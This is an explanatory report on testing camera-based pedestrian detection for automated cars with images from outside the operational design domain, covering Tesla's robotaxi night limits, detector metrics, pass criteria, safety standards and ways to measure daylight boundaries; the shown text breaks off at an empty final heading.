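# Testing driving perception with data from outside the operational design domain

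## What an operational design domain is, and why test outside it

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions under which an automated-driving system, or a single feature of it, is designed to work. This paraphrases the definition in standard J3016 of the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), which the car industry commonly follows and which *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) reproduces. The conditions can concern the environment, the place or the time of day, and they can also require that some feature of the road or the traffic be present or absent. A motorway function, for instance, might need a central barrier, dry asphalt and a road without pedestrians.

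A restricted dimension is a condition that the ODD limits. For example, if a car detects pedestrians with a camera and its developer allows automated driving only in daylight, ambient light is a restricted dimension. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built a pedestrian detector with this limit for SMIRK, an emergency-braking demonstrator that runs in a simulator. SMIRK's ODD includes only clear daytime weather with the sun overhead. Even for this small domain, the safety case (the structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe) needed 34 pieces of evidence.

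*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) explains that developers make their safety claims with respect to the ODD, and that nobody can assume the guarantees still hold outside it. It is still worth testing a function there, because the car can leave the ODD with the function switched on. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), a framework for autonomous farm machinery, calls for test scenarios that go past the ODD, to examine behaviour at the boundary and beyond it.

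An out-of-ODD set contains labelled images or scenes chosen to break at least one limit of the ODD. For the daytime detector, they would show dusk, night streets and tunnels. Some should fall just past the limit and others far past it. Engineers can also use such data to check where the ODD's boundary lies. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), half of the one million validation samples for aircraft collision avoidance came from parameter ranges widened by 10%. About 21% of the samples for one system and 26% for the other fell outside the known ODD, so the samples could reveal whether a description of the ODD was too broad. They did not test how well the aircraft avoided one another. For the daytime detector, good results on dark images can indicate how the car might cope after an unplanned exit from the ODD, but they do not by themselves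 justify driving at night.

### A time limit in practice

Tesla changed the time-of-day limit on its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, several times, sometimes extending the hours and sometimes shortening them. At launch in June 2025, the service ran from 6 am to midnight, according to Digital Trends. By September 2025 the cars ran until 2 am, according to Teslarati's *Tesla adjusts one key detail of Robotaxi operations in Austin* (2025). Tesla then changed the last pickup to 10 pm in late August 2026, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk reconnaît que les Robotaxis Tesla voient mal certains animaux* (2026), and to 11 pm at the start of October.

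When that last change came, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that the main task at night was to avoid running over pets that are hard to see, literally "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark" (quoted by Potter in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*). A camera needs light and contrast to separate an animal from the road. Tesla's cars rely on cameras alone, whereas cars from its competitor Waymo also carry radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and, as Digital Trends notes, operate around the clock. How much darkness restricts a function therefore depends on its sensors.

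Tesla dropped the limit within six weeks of the remark. TecnoAndroid's *Tesla Cybercab ad Austin* reports an extension to midnight, and Rockweew (2026), in *Tesla leva robô-táxi ao autódromo de Austin para o GP de F1*, reports a further extension to 1 am by 23 October. Late on 11 November, Texas time, Tesla announced that the service now ran day and night in every city. Tesla Mag's *Le Robotaxi de Tesla roule désormais 24 heures sur 24* (2026) and a report in the Hindi-language newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) both list Austin among the cities.

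These hours do not show what the cameras could do. OKDIARIO's *El robotaxi de Tesla en Austin ya circula hasta las 23:00* (2026) points out that Musk did not make clear whether the 11 pm limit depended on the work on animals, and TecnoAndroid attributes that extension to the arrival of more than a hundred new cars. Amar Ujala links the move to 24 hours with a software upgrade, but Tesla's announcement is one line long and contains no figures on detection. According to Tesla Mag, the company also did not say how many cars run at night or whether all of them do so without staff on board. In early October the sun sets in Austin shortly after seven, so a fleet that stops at 10 pm has already driven for more than two hours in the dark. The closing time therefore limits the amount of night driving but does not restrict the fleet to daylight, which would require it to stop at dusk.

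### What a detector reports

The detector is the learned component that finds objects in sensor data. SMIRK uses YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a widely used family of detectors. YOLO divides an image into a grid of cells, and each cell predicts boxes around possible objects, with a confidence score for each box. Several boxes often land on the same pedestrian. To remove the duplicates, the software computes the intersection over union of two boxes, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. This value is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. The final output is a list of boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and a score.

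Testers compare that list with boxes drawn by people or supplied by a simulator. They commonly count a pedestrian as found if a reported box overlaps the labelled one with an intersection over union of at least 0.5. The miss rate is the share of real objects that the detector fails to report, so missing 50 of 1,000 pedestrians is a miss rate of 5%. A false alarm is a report of an object that isn't there.

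Both depend on the confidence threshold, the score below which the system discards a box. If engineers set the threshold at 0.5 on daytime images, and at dusk the detector still draws boxes in the right places around pedestrians but with scores around 0.4, the car will miss those pedestrians. A lower threshold would recover them but would cause more false alarms, and in an emergency-braking system a false alarm can make the car brake hard for no reason.

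Research papers often summarise a detector's performance with one number, mean average precision. Testers compute it by varying the detector's threshold and plotting precision (the share of reports that are correct) against recall (the share of real objects found, which is one minus the miss rate). The area under that curve is the average precision for one class of object, and the mean over all classes is the mean average precision. This number is useful for comparing models, but a car drives with one threshold, and a fall in mean average precision from 0.8 to 0.7 doesn't show how many more pedestrians the car will miss at that threshold. One lesson Borg and colleagues draw from SMIRK is that evaluating object detection is not intuitive and that teams need internal training for it.

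### Two meanings of validation

In machine learning, developers use validation data while building a model to decide when to stop training, which version to keep and where to set the threshold. Abrecht and colleagues therefore count the validation set as development data, along with the training and test sets.

Safety engineers use "validation" in a different sense. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021) follows the quality standard ISO 9000 in defining it as confirmation, through objective evidence, that a product fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use. Both senses can appear in one document. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024), which concerns aviation, describes the usual division into training, validation and test datasets, and then a separate "ML data validation process" that should give assurance that the ODD and the requirements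 on its data are correct and complete. If the two senses are confused, a developer might tune a model on images that a colleague in the safety team had set aside as evidence.

Testing with an out-of-ODD set is validation in the safety-engineering sense. This report uses "validation" only in that sense and calls what machine learning knows as validation data "tuning data". The automotive standard ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), also distinguishes validation from verification. As Borg and colleagues summarize it, verification checks that the system meets its requirements in hazardous scenarios that the developer already knows, and validation looks for hazardous scenarios that are still unknown. Dark images can serve both purposes, because a pedestrian on an unlit road is an obvious hazard for a daytime function, but how the detector fails there may be unexpected.

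The test set should not be used for tuning. If engineers pick the threshold that gives the fewest misses on 500 night images, the miss rate on those images will understate the miss rate on new ones, because the threshold was chosen to suit them. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), the process that Borg and colleagues followed, requires verification data that had no influence on training. Hodge and colleagues go further and want independent testers, whose samples should include some designed to find the limits of the model's performance. Developers can still train on dark images to try to make the detector more robust, but these must be different from the test images. They should preferably come from other drives and other streets, since neighbouring frames of one video are nearly identical.

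### Outside the domain, or outside the data

People describe an ODD by conditions in the world, such as daylight, a dry road or a motorway, but the detector receives pixels. Abrecht and colleagues distinguish the distribution of weather, roads and traffic from the distribution of sensor data. They argue that nobody can specify an ODD down to the pixels, because the possible combinations are practically infinite. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), on vision-based aircraft landing, notes that as a result, the system-level boundaries of the ODD do not always match the boundaries in the data that matter to a learned component.

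Data unlike those a model was trained on are usually called out-of-distribution (OOD). Hodge and colleagues relate OOD data to the ODD with a picture of nested regions. The largest region, W, is the real world, including everything a system could experience. The ODD, C, lies inside W. M is the model's approximation of the ODD, and it leaves part of C uncovered because the developer collected too few data or faulty data there. M also contains gaps, B, where the data were adequate but the model failed to learn from them.

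Their example is a traffic-sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign lies outside C, while a rare European sign with only a handful of training images lies inside C but may fall outside M. If the model failed to learn a sign because of how its developers configured the training, that sign belongs to B. For a car that could drive itself everywhere (level 5, the highest level of automation), C would equal W, so there would be nothing outside C to test.

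Hodge and colleagues use OOD broadly, for samples outside the ODD as well as for samples that the model does not cover. That is convenient for a survey of detection methods, but it leaves no place for an image that lies outside the ODD and still resembles the training data. Such images turn up whenever a developer trains on a general collection that happens to include night scenes. If OOD refers to the training data alone, the daytime detector can meet four combinations:

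| | Like the training data | Unlike the training data (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the ODD** | A pedestrian at noon under a clear sky, as in thousands of training images | A pedestrian against low winter sun that shines straight into the lens, when all the training images date from summer |
| **Outside the ODD** | A pedestrian on a well-lit city street at night, when the training collection included many such streets | A pedestrian on an unlit country road, visible only in the headlights, when the training data held no night scenes |

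A warning system that reacts to unfamiliar images could therefore fail to warn on the well-lit street, where the car has left its ODD, and raise a false alarm in the winter sun, where the car is still within it.

Hodge and colleagues use a model trained on daytime images and then used at night to illustrate what statisticians call covariate shift. The distribution of images, p(x), changes, while the relation between an image and its correct label, p(y|x), stays the same. Brightness and contrast are different after sunset, but a pedestrian should still be labelled as a pedestrian. More varied training data can help with this kind of shift, but not where the camera has recorded no trace of the person.

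### How a car comes to be outside its domain

An ODD exit occurs when conditions stop satisfying the ODD while the function is active. A metro runs in a closed system, so its engineers can model all of its surroundings. In *Towards Virtual Testing of Perception in the Railway Domain*, Wild, Becker and colleagues consider full coverage unfeasible for open surroundings. They conclude that an automated system must detect ODD exits and move to a safe state, for instance by halting or handing over control. Roads are also open surroundings, and light can take a daytime function out of its ODD in several ways.

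Dusk can take a car out of its operational design domain gradually. A journey may begin in full daylight and end in the dark, with no event to mark the exit. In a tunnel the change is abrupt. At 100 km/h a car covers 28 metres every second, so it may be well inside before its camera has adjusted to the lower light. A map can warn of a tunnel in advance if the map is correct and the driving function uses it.

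A car may be late to detect that it has left its ODD, even when the exit happens at a clear moment. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is investigating a possible fault of this kind in Tesla's supervised driver-assistance system. According to OKDIARIO, the question is whether the system recognises a loss of visibility and warns the driver in time; the agency cites glare, fog and airborne dust, and lists nine crashes under study. The inquiry covers neither the Austin robotaxis nor darkness itself, which a footnote in the agency's letter treats as a condition that headlights can remedy. But a daytime-only function could be similarly late to detect nightfall, and until it did, the car would drive outside its ODD as if it were still inside.

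Some drivers switch the function on at night because the button works, or leave it on after sunset. Abrecht and colleagues assume for their analysis that people use the system as intended. A developer who follows SOTIF cannot make that assumption, because the standard covers reasonably foreseeable misuse (though not deliberate attacks), and a tired driver using the function after dark is easy to foresee. If the car blocks the function from starting in the dark, the developer needs to test that the block works.

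A vehicle still needs working perception after it detects that it has left its ODD. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) says that a system that can no longer meet the requirements of its ODD must either reduce what it does or bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, usually a stop. Slowing down and pulling over take several seconds. During that time, a daytime-only car in the dark is still moving and depends on its detector to find anyone in its path.

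## Decide what counts as safe behaviour outside the domain

A tester who runs the daytime detector on a thousand night scenes will get a miss rate, probably higher than in daylight. To judge from that rate whether the car has failed, the tester needs pass criteria, which the developer should write before the run so that nobody can fit them to the results.

### Why the daytime pass mark does not carry over

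A pass mark depends on assumptions about the domain. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, derives one for a stop-sign detector. The safety analysis first sets how many signs the car may miss in 1,000 miles. Dividing that by the number of signs a car is expected to meet in those miles gives the tolerable probability of missing any one sign. The camera records each sign many times during the approach, so engineers then decide how many frames must contain a detection. They also use the car's top speed and worst braking to work out how far from the sign the car must be when it detects it. In Hawkins's example, the detector must find stop signs on the car's path in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres.

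A daytime function that shuts down promptly at dusk might cover one mile in the dark for every thousand in daylight, so a higher miss rate in the dark would add little to the total risk. If the function fails to detect dusk and keeps driving all evening, it covers many more miles in the dark, and the added risk may no longer be small.

The detection range a car needs also depends on its speed. A car that begins to brake after one second, at 4 m/s², needs about 38 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 17 metres from 30 km/h. If the detector first picks out a pedestrian at 25 metres in the dark, the faster car will hit the pedestrian and the slower one will stop in time. Worse detection can therefore be acceptable outside the ODD, provided that the car detects the decline and responds to it. The daytime pass mark would fail a car that had slowed down and stopped safely, and it would pass a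 car that detected well on lit streets without checking whether the car had detected nightfall.

### Which outcomes to accept

It is acceptable for the detector to do as well on a well-lit street at night as at noon, as it may. It is also acceptable for detection to weaken if the monitor flags the problem early enough for the car to respond, or for the function to refuse to start in the dark. Missing a pedestrian without a timely flag is unacceptable, and so is a false detection that makes the car brake. Hawkins explains that a needless stop raises the risk of a rear-end collision, and that unpredictable behaviour can lead other vehicles into sudden overtaking. Needless hard braking is unacceptable even when the monitor raises a flag, because the driver behind cannot see the flag.

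The table gives one testable requirement for each outcome. The figures are illustrative and assume a car travelling at 50 km/h. The car brakes at 4 m/s² once the detector has reported a pedestrian in three consecutive frames. When the monitor raises a flag, the car brakes more gently, at 2 m/s², and stops in about 62 metres. Both stopping distances include a one-second delay.

| Outcome outside the ODD | Verdict | Requirement for the daytime-only detector |
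|---|---|---|
| Detection still meets its requirement | Accept | The detector reports the pedestrian in three consecutive frames before the car is within 38 metres. |
| Detection weakens, and the monitor flags it in time | Accept | If the detector fails to do so, the monitor has already raised its flag at least 62 metres before the pedestrian. |
| The function refuses to start | Accept | When a driver presses the button in light below the ODD's limit, the function stays off and the display gives the reason. |
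| Unflagged miss | Reject | The car never comes within 38 metres of a pedestrian without either three consecutive detections or a flag raised by 62 metres. |
| False detection that causes braking | Reject | On a dark road with nobody in the car's path, the detector never reports a pedestrian in three consecutive frames. |

The criterion "never" applies to a single encounter or a single stretch of empty road. A flag that comes too late counts as a missing flag. The developer must also decide how many failures the whole test set may contain, because no finite test can show that the failure rate is zero.

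A car can satisfy the first requirement without recognising that it has left its ODD. Suppose it detects every pedestrian on a lit street while the monitor raises no flag, and then turns into an unlit street. Testers should accept the encounters on the lit street but log the missing flag separately, as a failure to recognise the exit from the ODD.

### Criteria with only one reading

A numerical requirement can still be ambiguous. In Hawkins's example, the detector must not report a nonexistent stop sign "with a probability > 99% per frame". One engineer could read this as a limit on the detector's confidence score, and another as permission for false detections in up to 99% of frames. The rule about 95% of frames also lets a detector miss one sign in twenty completely, if every sign appears in the same number of frames and the detector finds the others in every frame. A pass criterion for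 pedestrians should therefore apply to whole encounters.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives sample requirements for a component that judges whether a car is inside its ODD. The component must classify at least 99% of cases correctly by day and night, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. Elsewhere, the paper requires it to compute a confidence score at least five times a second, or 180,000 times in ten hours. If each score counts as a classification, the 99% rule allows 1,800 errors in that time and the other rule allows one. The paper presents these requirements as a proof of concept. A developer could remove the conflict by defining what counts as one classification, which for a daytime function could be one passage from light into darkness.

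Misses and false detections also need separate limits. Hawkins combines the requirements on missed signs, false detections and position into a mean average precision of at least 0.90, and says the developer must justify this threshold against each requirement. The combined number is less useful outside the ODD, because a miss can be acceptable if the monitor has flagged the darkness in time, but a false detection that causes braking is not.

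Developers also need a basis for the numbers. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, ISO 21448 accepts several principles for judging the remaining risk, including that the function should be at least as good as the system it replaces and that the risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Developers then turn the overall criterion into targets for particular classes of scenario. If they choose a competent human driver as the benchmark, they should compare the system's performance in a night scene with that of a human driving at night, who also sees less than at noon.

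### What the standards require

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a scenario that can set off a hazard. Darkness is a triggering condition for a camera-based function, and reasonably foreseeable misuse can be one too. The standard devotes one subclause to analysing misuse and another to whether the system's response to triggering conditions is acceptable. For a test in the dark, that response includes the flag and the stop as well as the detections.

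ISO 21448 also lists functional restrictions among the measures for reducing risk. A daylight limit is therefore a safety measure, and the developer needs evidence that it works. The standard's introduction gives technical reviews, simulation and the injection of triggering conditions as examples of verification measures. Using a set of dark images is one way to inject darkness as a triggering condition, but the introduction does not prescribe it.

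ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions of a vehicle's electronics, to AI components. It is a Publicly Available Specification (PAS), which has a lower status than a full international standard. The document focuses on principles for building a safety argument for each project. ISO explains that applications of AI vary too widely, and the state of the art changes too fast, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk.

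It still contains binding requirements for anyone who claims conformity. Hawkins lists several that affect a test at the edge of the ODD:

- Every test case for an AI component must have pass/fail criteria.
- Testers must derive their cases with an appropriate combination of established methods. Boundary-value analysis, which tests at a limit and close to it on either side, is one of them. The others are analysis of the requirements, grouping of equivalent inputs, and guessing at likely errors from experience.
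- If the AI system meets its requirements in only a limited part of its input space, the developer must report this to the team responsible for the surrounding system.

For a daytime function, boundary-value analysis leads to testing with images of dusk. The words "appropriate combination" leave some room for judgement, so the requirement does not by itself oblige every developer to use that method. Hawkins's example shows what a report on part of the input space could contain. The chosen model keeps its mean average precision at 0.90 or above until the simulated haze reaches a strength of 0.5, and the surrounding system must deal with anything thicker.

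ISO/PAS 8800 also requires test cases to verify the component "within the specified input space". A developer could conclude that tests of the daytime detector may stop at the daylight limit, but the monitor has to recognise darkness, so its input space must include dark images. If the monitor is itself a learned component, it falls under ISO/PAS 8800 too, because the standard also covers AI used as a safety mechanism. Hawkins describes a simpler safeguard, a processing step that can reject an image as too dark before it reaches the detector, after which the vehicle can enter a safe state. Testing that step also requires dark images.

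UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, requires a safety case. Each clause states a requirement, followed by "prompt elements", which Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* describes as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. According to its publisher, Underwriters Laboratories, the standard sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable levels of risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that the people who write the safety case must therefore define "safe" themselves. The safety case must cover the response to abnormal conditions, including violations of the ODD, but the developer chooses the pass mark for that response.

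UL 4600 is more specific about evidence for perception. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) examined the version put to a vote before publication. That version required manufacturers to supply at least the rates of misses and false alarms to support a claim that perception performs acceptably. Manufacturers could add other metrics, but the standard prescribed no particular perception tests.

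The two standards also differ on deliberate abuse. ISO 21448 excludes actions that clearly violate the intended use, whereas UL 4600 covers reasonably foreseeable abuse. ISO 21448 probably wouldn't cover an owner who shines a lamp on the light sensor to make the daytime function start at night. A UL 4600 safety case might have to consider this trick if it is reasonably foreseeable.

### What researchers recommend

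Researchers go further than these requirements, but their recommendations are not binding. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain*, for example, calls for scenarios beyond the ODD. Its framework also addresses how to treat a condition that the ODD does not mention, which testers must settle earlier. A restrictive description excludes anything unlisted, so night driving would be outside an ODD that has no entry for light. A permissive description would include it. The framework treats the ODD as a whole as restrictive by default, but once the ODD lists a condition, all unlisted variants of that condition are included.

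*Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) recommends that a vehicle determine at all times whether it is still within its ODD, including under foreseeable misuse. If it has left the ODD, it should fall back to a safe minimum of functions and resume full operation once the cause has gone. For the daytime car, this suggests a further test at the far end of a tunnel, where the function may resume. The paper also recommends that the vehicle recognise when it meets a scenario unlike any its developers have tested, even inside the ODD.

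### Does anything outside the domain need testing?

A developer might object that the ODD exists to limit what developers claim for the function. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* supports this view, noting that ODD definitions constrain the scope of safety cases and testing. UL 4600 likewise ties a safety case to a given application in a given environment. If nobody has claimed that the daytime detector works at night, a night test seems to have no claim to check.

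Abbaspour and colleagues found a hazard that this reasoning can miss when they analysed a supervised feature that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on motorways. In their hazard analysis under ISO 26262, they considered the feature coming on by mistake on a road near a motorway. They classed this as "Not safety relevant since driver is responsible for ensuring safe ODD activation", and so required no safe state. They then used ISO 21448 to analyse a case in which the car wrongly locates itself on the motorway and offers the feature, and the driver accepts. A badly computed path then takes the car out of its lane and into another vehicle or an object. The possible injuries were severe and the driver could not be sure of preventing them, so the standard required an assessment of the remaining risk.

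The first analysis relied on the driver knowing where the feature may operate, but the information from the car was wrong. A car that offered its daytime function after sunset would mislead its driver in the same way.

A developer who limits a function to daylight also promises that it will recognise when daylight ends and respond safely, and this promise is a requirement that needs a test. In the example from Abbaspour and colleagues, the system must request a safe state within 100 milliseconds if its confidence of being inside the ODD falls below 0.80. SMIRK is required to reject unfamiliar input, and vehicle regulations also deal with ODD exits. Daylight data cannot verify these requirements, because a monitor that always reported "inside" would pass every daylight test.

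A hypothetical example in the agricultural framework excludes people two metres tall or more from the ODD of an autonomous tractor, because its algorithm might classify them as trees. The exclusion limits which people the system is claimed to detect, but tall people can still enter the field.

The objection holds for the detector's own performance. If the car reliably refuses to start in the dark and reliably stops when darkness falls, a high miss rate at night is not in itself a defect, although it shows how much safety depends on the monitor.

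A developer can also reasonably spend the test budget elsewhere when a condition is rare enough. Abbaspour and colleagues use a target of at most one undesired event per million kilometres as an example. Suppose a car would encounter darkness at noon under volcanic ash once in ten million kilometres. Even if every encounter led to an undesired event, these events would use up only a tenth of the target. Ordinary nightfall comes every day, so it can't be dismissed this way. A developer also can't keep dismissing rare conditions one by one, because ten of them at this rate would use up the whole target. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* notes that UL 4600 highly recommends adding up the risks of the whole system.

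## Turn the boundary into something measurable

One pass criterion requires the function to stay off when a driver presses the button in light below the ODD's limit. Testers can check this only if the limit is measurable, and "daylight only" is not. Two engineers labelling the same footage could disagree about whether a street ten minutes after sunset or a tunnel at noon counts as daylight, and the ODD's wording would not settle it.

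Crash databases also differ in how they classify light. Fotios and Robbins (2022) report in *Incorrect categorisation of ambient light level* that some sort it into daylight and dark, while others record civil twilight separately. Barzamini, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Specifying Operational Design Domain in Autonomous Driving for Comprehensive Data Evaluation* that ODD definitions are often so ambiguous that it is hard to check whether a dataset contains the conditions they name.

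### Stand-ins for daylight

Clock time is the easiest proxy for daylight to apply, but also the crudest. In Austin, it is still broad daylight at 7 pm in June, but in December the sun has been down for more than an hour by then.

Defining the boundary by sun elevation, the angle of the sun above the horizon, removes the effect of the seasons, and a car can calculate this angle from its position, the date and the time. Civil twilight lasts until the sun is 6° below the horizon, nautical twilight until 12° and astronomical twilight until 18°. But the calculation does not include cloud cover. In *Unveiling the temporal dynamics of diurnal and crepuscular illumination*, measurements under three kinds of weather showed sharp shifts in light whenever a passing cloud blocked the sun.

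Illuminance is the amount of light falling on a surface, in lux (lx). *Variation of outdoor illumination as a function of solar elevation* (Spitschan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2016) reports measurements of light from the sky at two sites in North America. For the extremes, it gives up to 100,000 lx in sunlight, about 0.2 lx in moonlight and about 0.001 lx under the stars. The other values in the table below are rough typical figures.

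The last column uses the lighting classes from PAS 1883, the British specification *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020). It defines day as more than 2,000 lx, night as less than 1 lx and low-ambient lighting as anything in between. BSI, the British standards body, withdrew the specification in March 2025, and *PAS 1883:2025* (BSI, 2025) is now a guide to its international successor, ISO 34503. The old figures are still a convenient starting point.

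| Condition | Typical illuminance | Class in PAS 1883 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sunlight | up to 100,000 lx | Day |
| Overcast day | 1,000 to 10,000 lx | Day, or low-ambient under the thickest cloud |
| Sunset, clear sky | about 400 lx | Low-ambient |
| Lit residential street at night | about 5 to 10 lx | Low-ambient |
| End of civil twilight | about 3 lx | Low-ambient |
| Unlit road, full moon | about 0.2 lx | Night |
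| Unlit road, starlight | about 0.001 lx | Night |

With a limit of 2,000 lx, the function could shut off at noon under a storm cloud. The classes also group a lit street at midnight with late twilight, although twilight is even and street lighting is patchy, with bright lamps in the camera's view. Those lamps can matter more than the low light level. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) describes a system that uses a camera to confirm obstacles found by radar. In 92 evening samples, the system missed no obstacles, but only 27% of its confirmations were correct, compared with 77% in controlled daytime tests. The paper attributes the drop to street lighting and reflective surfaces.

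Testers also have to decide where to measure the light. The US rule on automatic emergency braking defines ambient illumination as the light at the test surface, excluding any from the vehicle under test. Without that exclusion, a car's own headlights could make an unlit road count as a lit one. Many cars already measure ambient light. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, has tested systems that switch on the headlights when the light drops to a set level, such as at dusk. A developer could use the same kind of sensor to enforce a daylight limit, though it measures the light at the car, not at a pedestrian 40 metres ahead.

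Camera exposure and gain are closer to what the detector receives. Exposure is how long the sensor collects light for each frame, and gain is the amplification applied afterwards. In dim light the camera raises both, which causes blur and noise. At 50 km/h a car moves 28 centimetres during a 20-millisecond exposure. The camera can log these settings with every frame at no extra cost, but a limit based on them applies only to that camera model. The settings can also mislead. Oncoming headlights may cause the camera to shorten its exposure as if the scene were bright, even though a pedestrian beside them is in the dark.

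Contrast at the object is the difference in brightness between an object, such as a pedestrian, and its background, divided by the brightness of the background. Visual Expert, a specialist's website on human vision, criticises using 3.2 lx, a common figure for twilight, to judge whether a driver could have seen something. It argues that visibility depends on contrast and that different tasks need different amounts of light. The same objection applies to a camera, since a person in a dark coat on dark asphalt can be nearly invisible at a light level where a person in a white coat is obvious. Contrast is nevertheless a poor limit for the ODD, because it differs for every object and the car cannot measure it for a pedestrian it hasn't found. Testers can measure it afterwards from the labelled boxes.

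The next table shows how each measure treats four awkward cases.

| Measure | Tunnel at noon | Lit street at midnight | Low sun ahead | Oncoming headlights at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock time | Day | Night | Day | Night, as on an empty road |
| Sun elevation | Day | Night | Day, unless the limit also covers the sun's direction | Night, as on an empty road |
| Illuminance at the road | Shows the drop | Similar to late twilight | Day until shortly before sunset | Changes little on a meter that faces the sky |
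| Exposure and gain | Show the drop once the camera has adjusted | Vary with the lamps in view | Suggest a bright scene | Suggest a brighter road than there is |
| Contrast at the object | Shows how well the object stands out | Shows it | Shows it, if glare has not washed out the image | Shows it, with the same reservation |

No single quantity would sort all four correctly. A developer can still set the limit in one quantity, preferably one the car can determine while driving, as long as testers record the others with each scene. They can then see from the data whether misses follow contrast more closely than lux.

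### How ISO 34503 organises the conditions

Light is one of many conditions an ODD may limit. ISO 34503, the international standard for specifying ODDs (ISO, 2023), arranges these conditions in a tree with three main branches. Scenery covers what does not move, such as roads, junctions and tunnels. Environmental conditions are weather, particulates such as fog or smoke, illumination and connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. The standard also provides a format for including a condition, excluding it or making it depend on another, with a subclause on objective boundaries.

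PAS 1883 made a developer who names a broad attribute in the ODD responsible for everything below it in the taxonomy of attributes. Under "day", it listed the sun's elevation and whether the sun is in front, behind or to one side. An ODD that allows "day" would therefore include driving straight into a low sun unless the developer explicitly excludes it.

ISO 34503 distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, the conditions where the system will be deployed. If the target domain is larger than the ODD, the developer needs measures to reduce the risk in the remainder. For a daytime-only system sold in northern Norway, the remainder includes weeks of winter without a sunrise. The standard also describes testing scenarios outside the ODD as important for ensuring that nobody misuses the system there. It does not specify test procedures or how to monitor each condition.

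An ODD can also set no limit on lighting. PAS 1883 includes such an ODD from the Capri project, which tested an automated vehicle in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. The ODD allowed day, night and artificial light, but limited rain to 10 mm per hour and wind to 15 m/s. A set of dark images would therefore have been inside it.

### From one limit to test bands

Once the limit has a value, boundary-value analysis can turn it into bands. For a daytime function with a limit of 2,000 lx, a developer might choose these:

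- Just inside, from 2,000 to 4,000 lx. The detector must still meet its daytime requirement here, and the monitor should not raise its flag.
- Just outside, from 1,000 to 2,000 lx. The detector may work almost as well as before, so these scenes mainly test whether the monitor recognises the exit.
- Far outside, below 1 lx. These scenes show what happens if the car is still driving when the camera can barely record anything.

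The gap from 1 to 1,000 lx needs its own bands, since dusk and most lit streets fall there. Each band can cover a factor of ten. Equal steps of 100 lx would divide late afternoon finely but put nearly all of dusk and night into a single band.

Light also changes quickly at dusk. During civil twilight it falls from about 400 lx to about 3 lx in roughly half an hour, halving about every four minutes. One label for a twenty-minute drive would cover several bands, so each scene needs its own reading.

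The bands near the limit must be wider than the measurement error. If a meter can be wrong by 10%, a scene measured at 1,950 lx may be on either side of the limit. ISO 34503 lets testers classify a scenario as inside the ODD, outside it or at the boundary, and this scene belongs at the boundary. Some limits have no scale, such as whether a car is in a tunnel. If an ODD excludes tunnels, the near-boundary scenes are the stretches of road just before and just after the entrance.

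### Conditions that fail only together

Testing one limit at a time can miss failures that occur only when two conditions combine. Suppose a detector needs a contrast of 0.15 after noise and blur, and a pedestrian has a contrast of 0.4 on a dry afternoon. If dusk and rain each halve the contrast, the detector still finds the pedestrian in either condition alone, at 0.2, but misses the pedestrian at dusk in the rain, when the contrast falls to 0.1. These numbers are invented, but real detectors do fail this way.

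*PaniCar* (2025) studied how emergency lights affect object detectors. The researchers filmed a grey Ford Fiesta from five metres away with emergency lights on its roof, measured the ambient light with a lux meter and ran four pretrained detectors on the frames. The detectors' confidence that the object was a car stayed high in good light, even with the emergency lights flashing, and in the dark with them off. It became unstable when the lights flashed in the dark. A tester who tried darkness and emergency lights separately would have passed all four detectors.

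PAS 1883 advised developers to consider combinations of weather conditions and gave the example of a top speed that depends on the weather, 70 mph when it is dry and 40 mph in rain. It also pointed out that a checklist with one row per condition is poorly suited to such a rule.

For the daytime function, the combined cases should include scenes inside both limits. If the ODD allows light down to 2,000 lx and rain up to 7.6 mm per hour, a scene at 2,200 lx and 7 mm per hour is within the ODD. A failure there would mean that the ODD is too broad and needs a conditional limit, such as no rain below 5,000 lx. Three bands each for light and rain make nine cases, but three bands for each of ten conditions would make 59,049. Developers therefore have to choose combinations for which they can name a mechanism, such as wet asphalt reflecting street lamps.

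### Boundaries from experts

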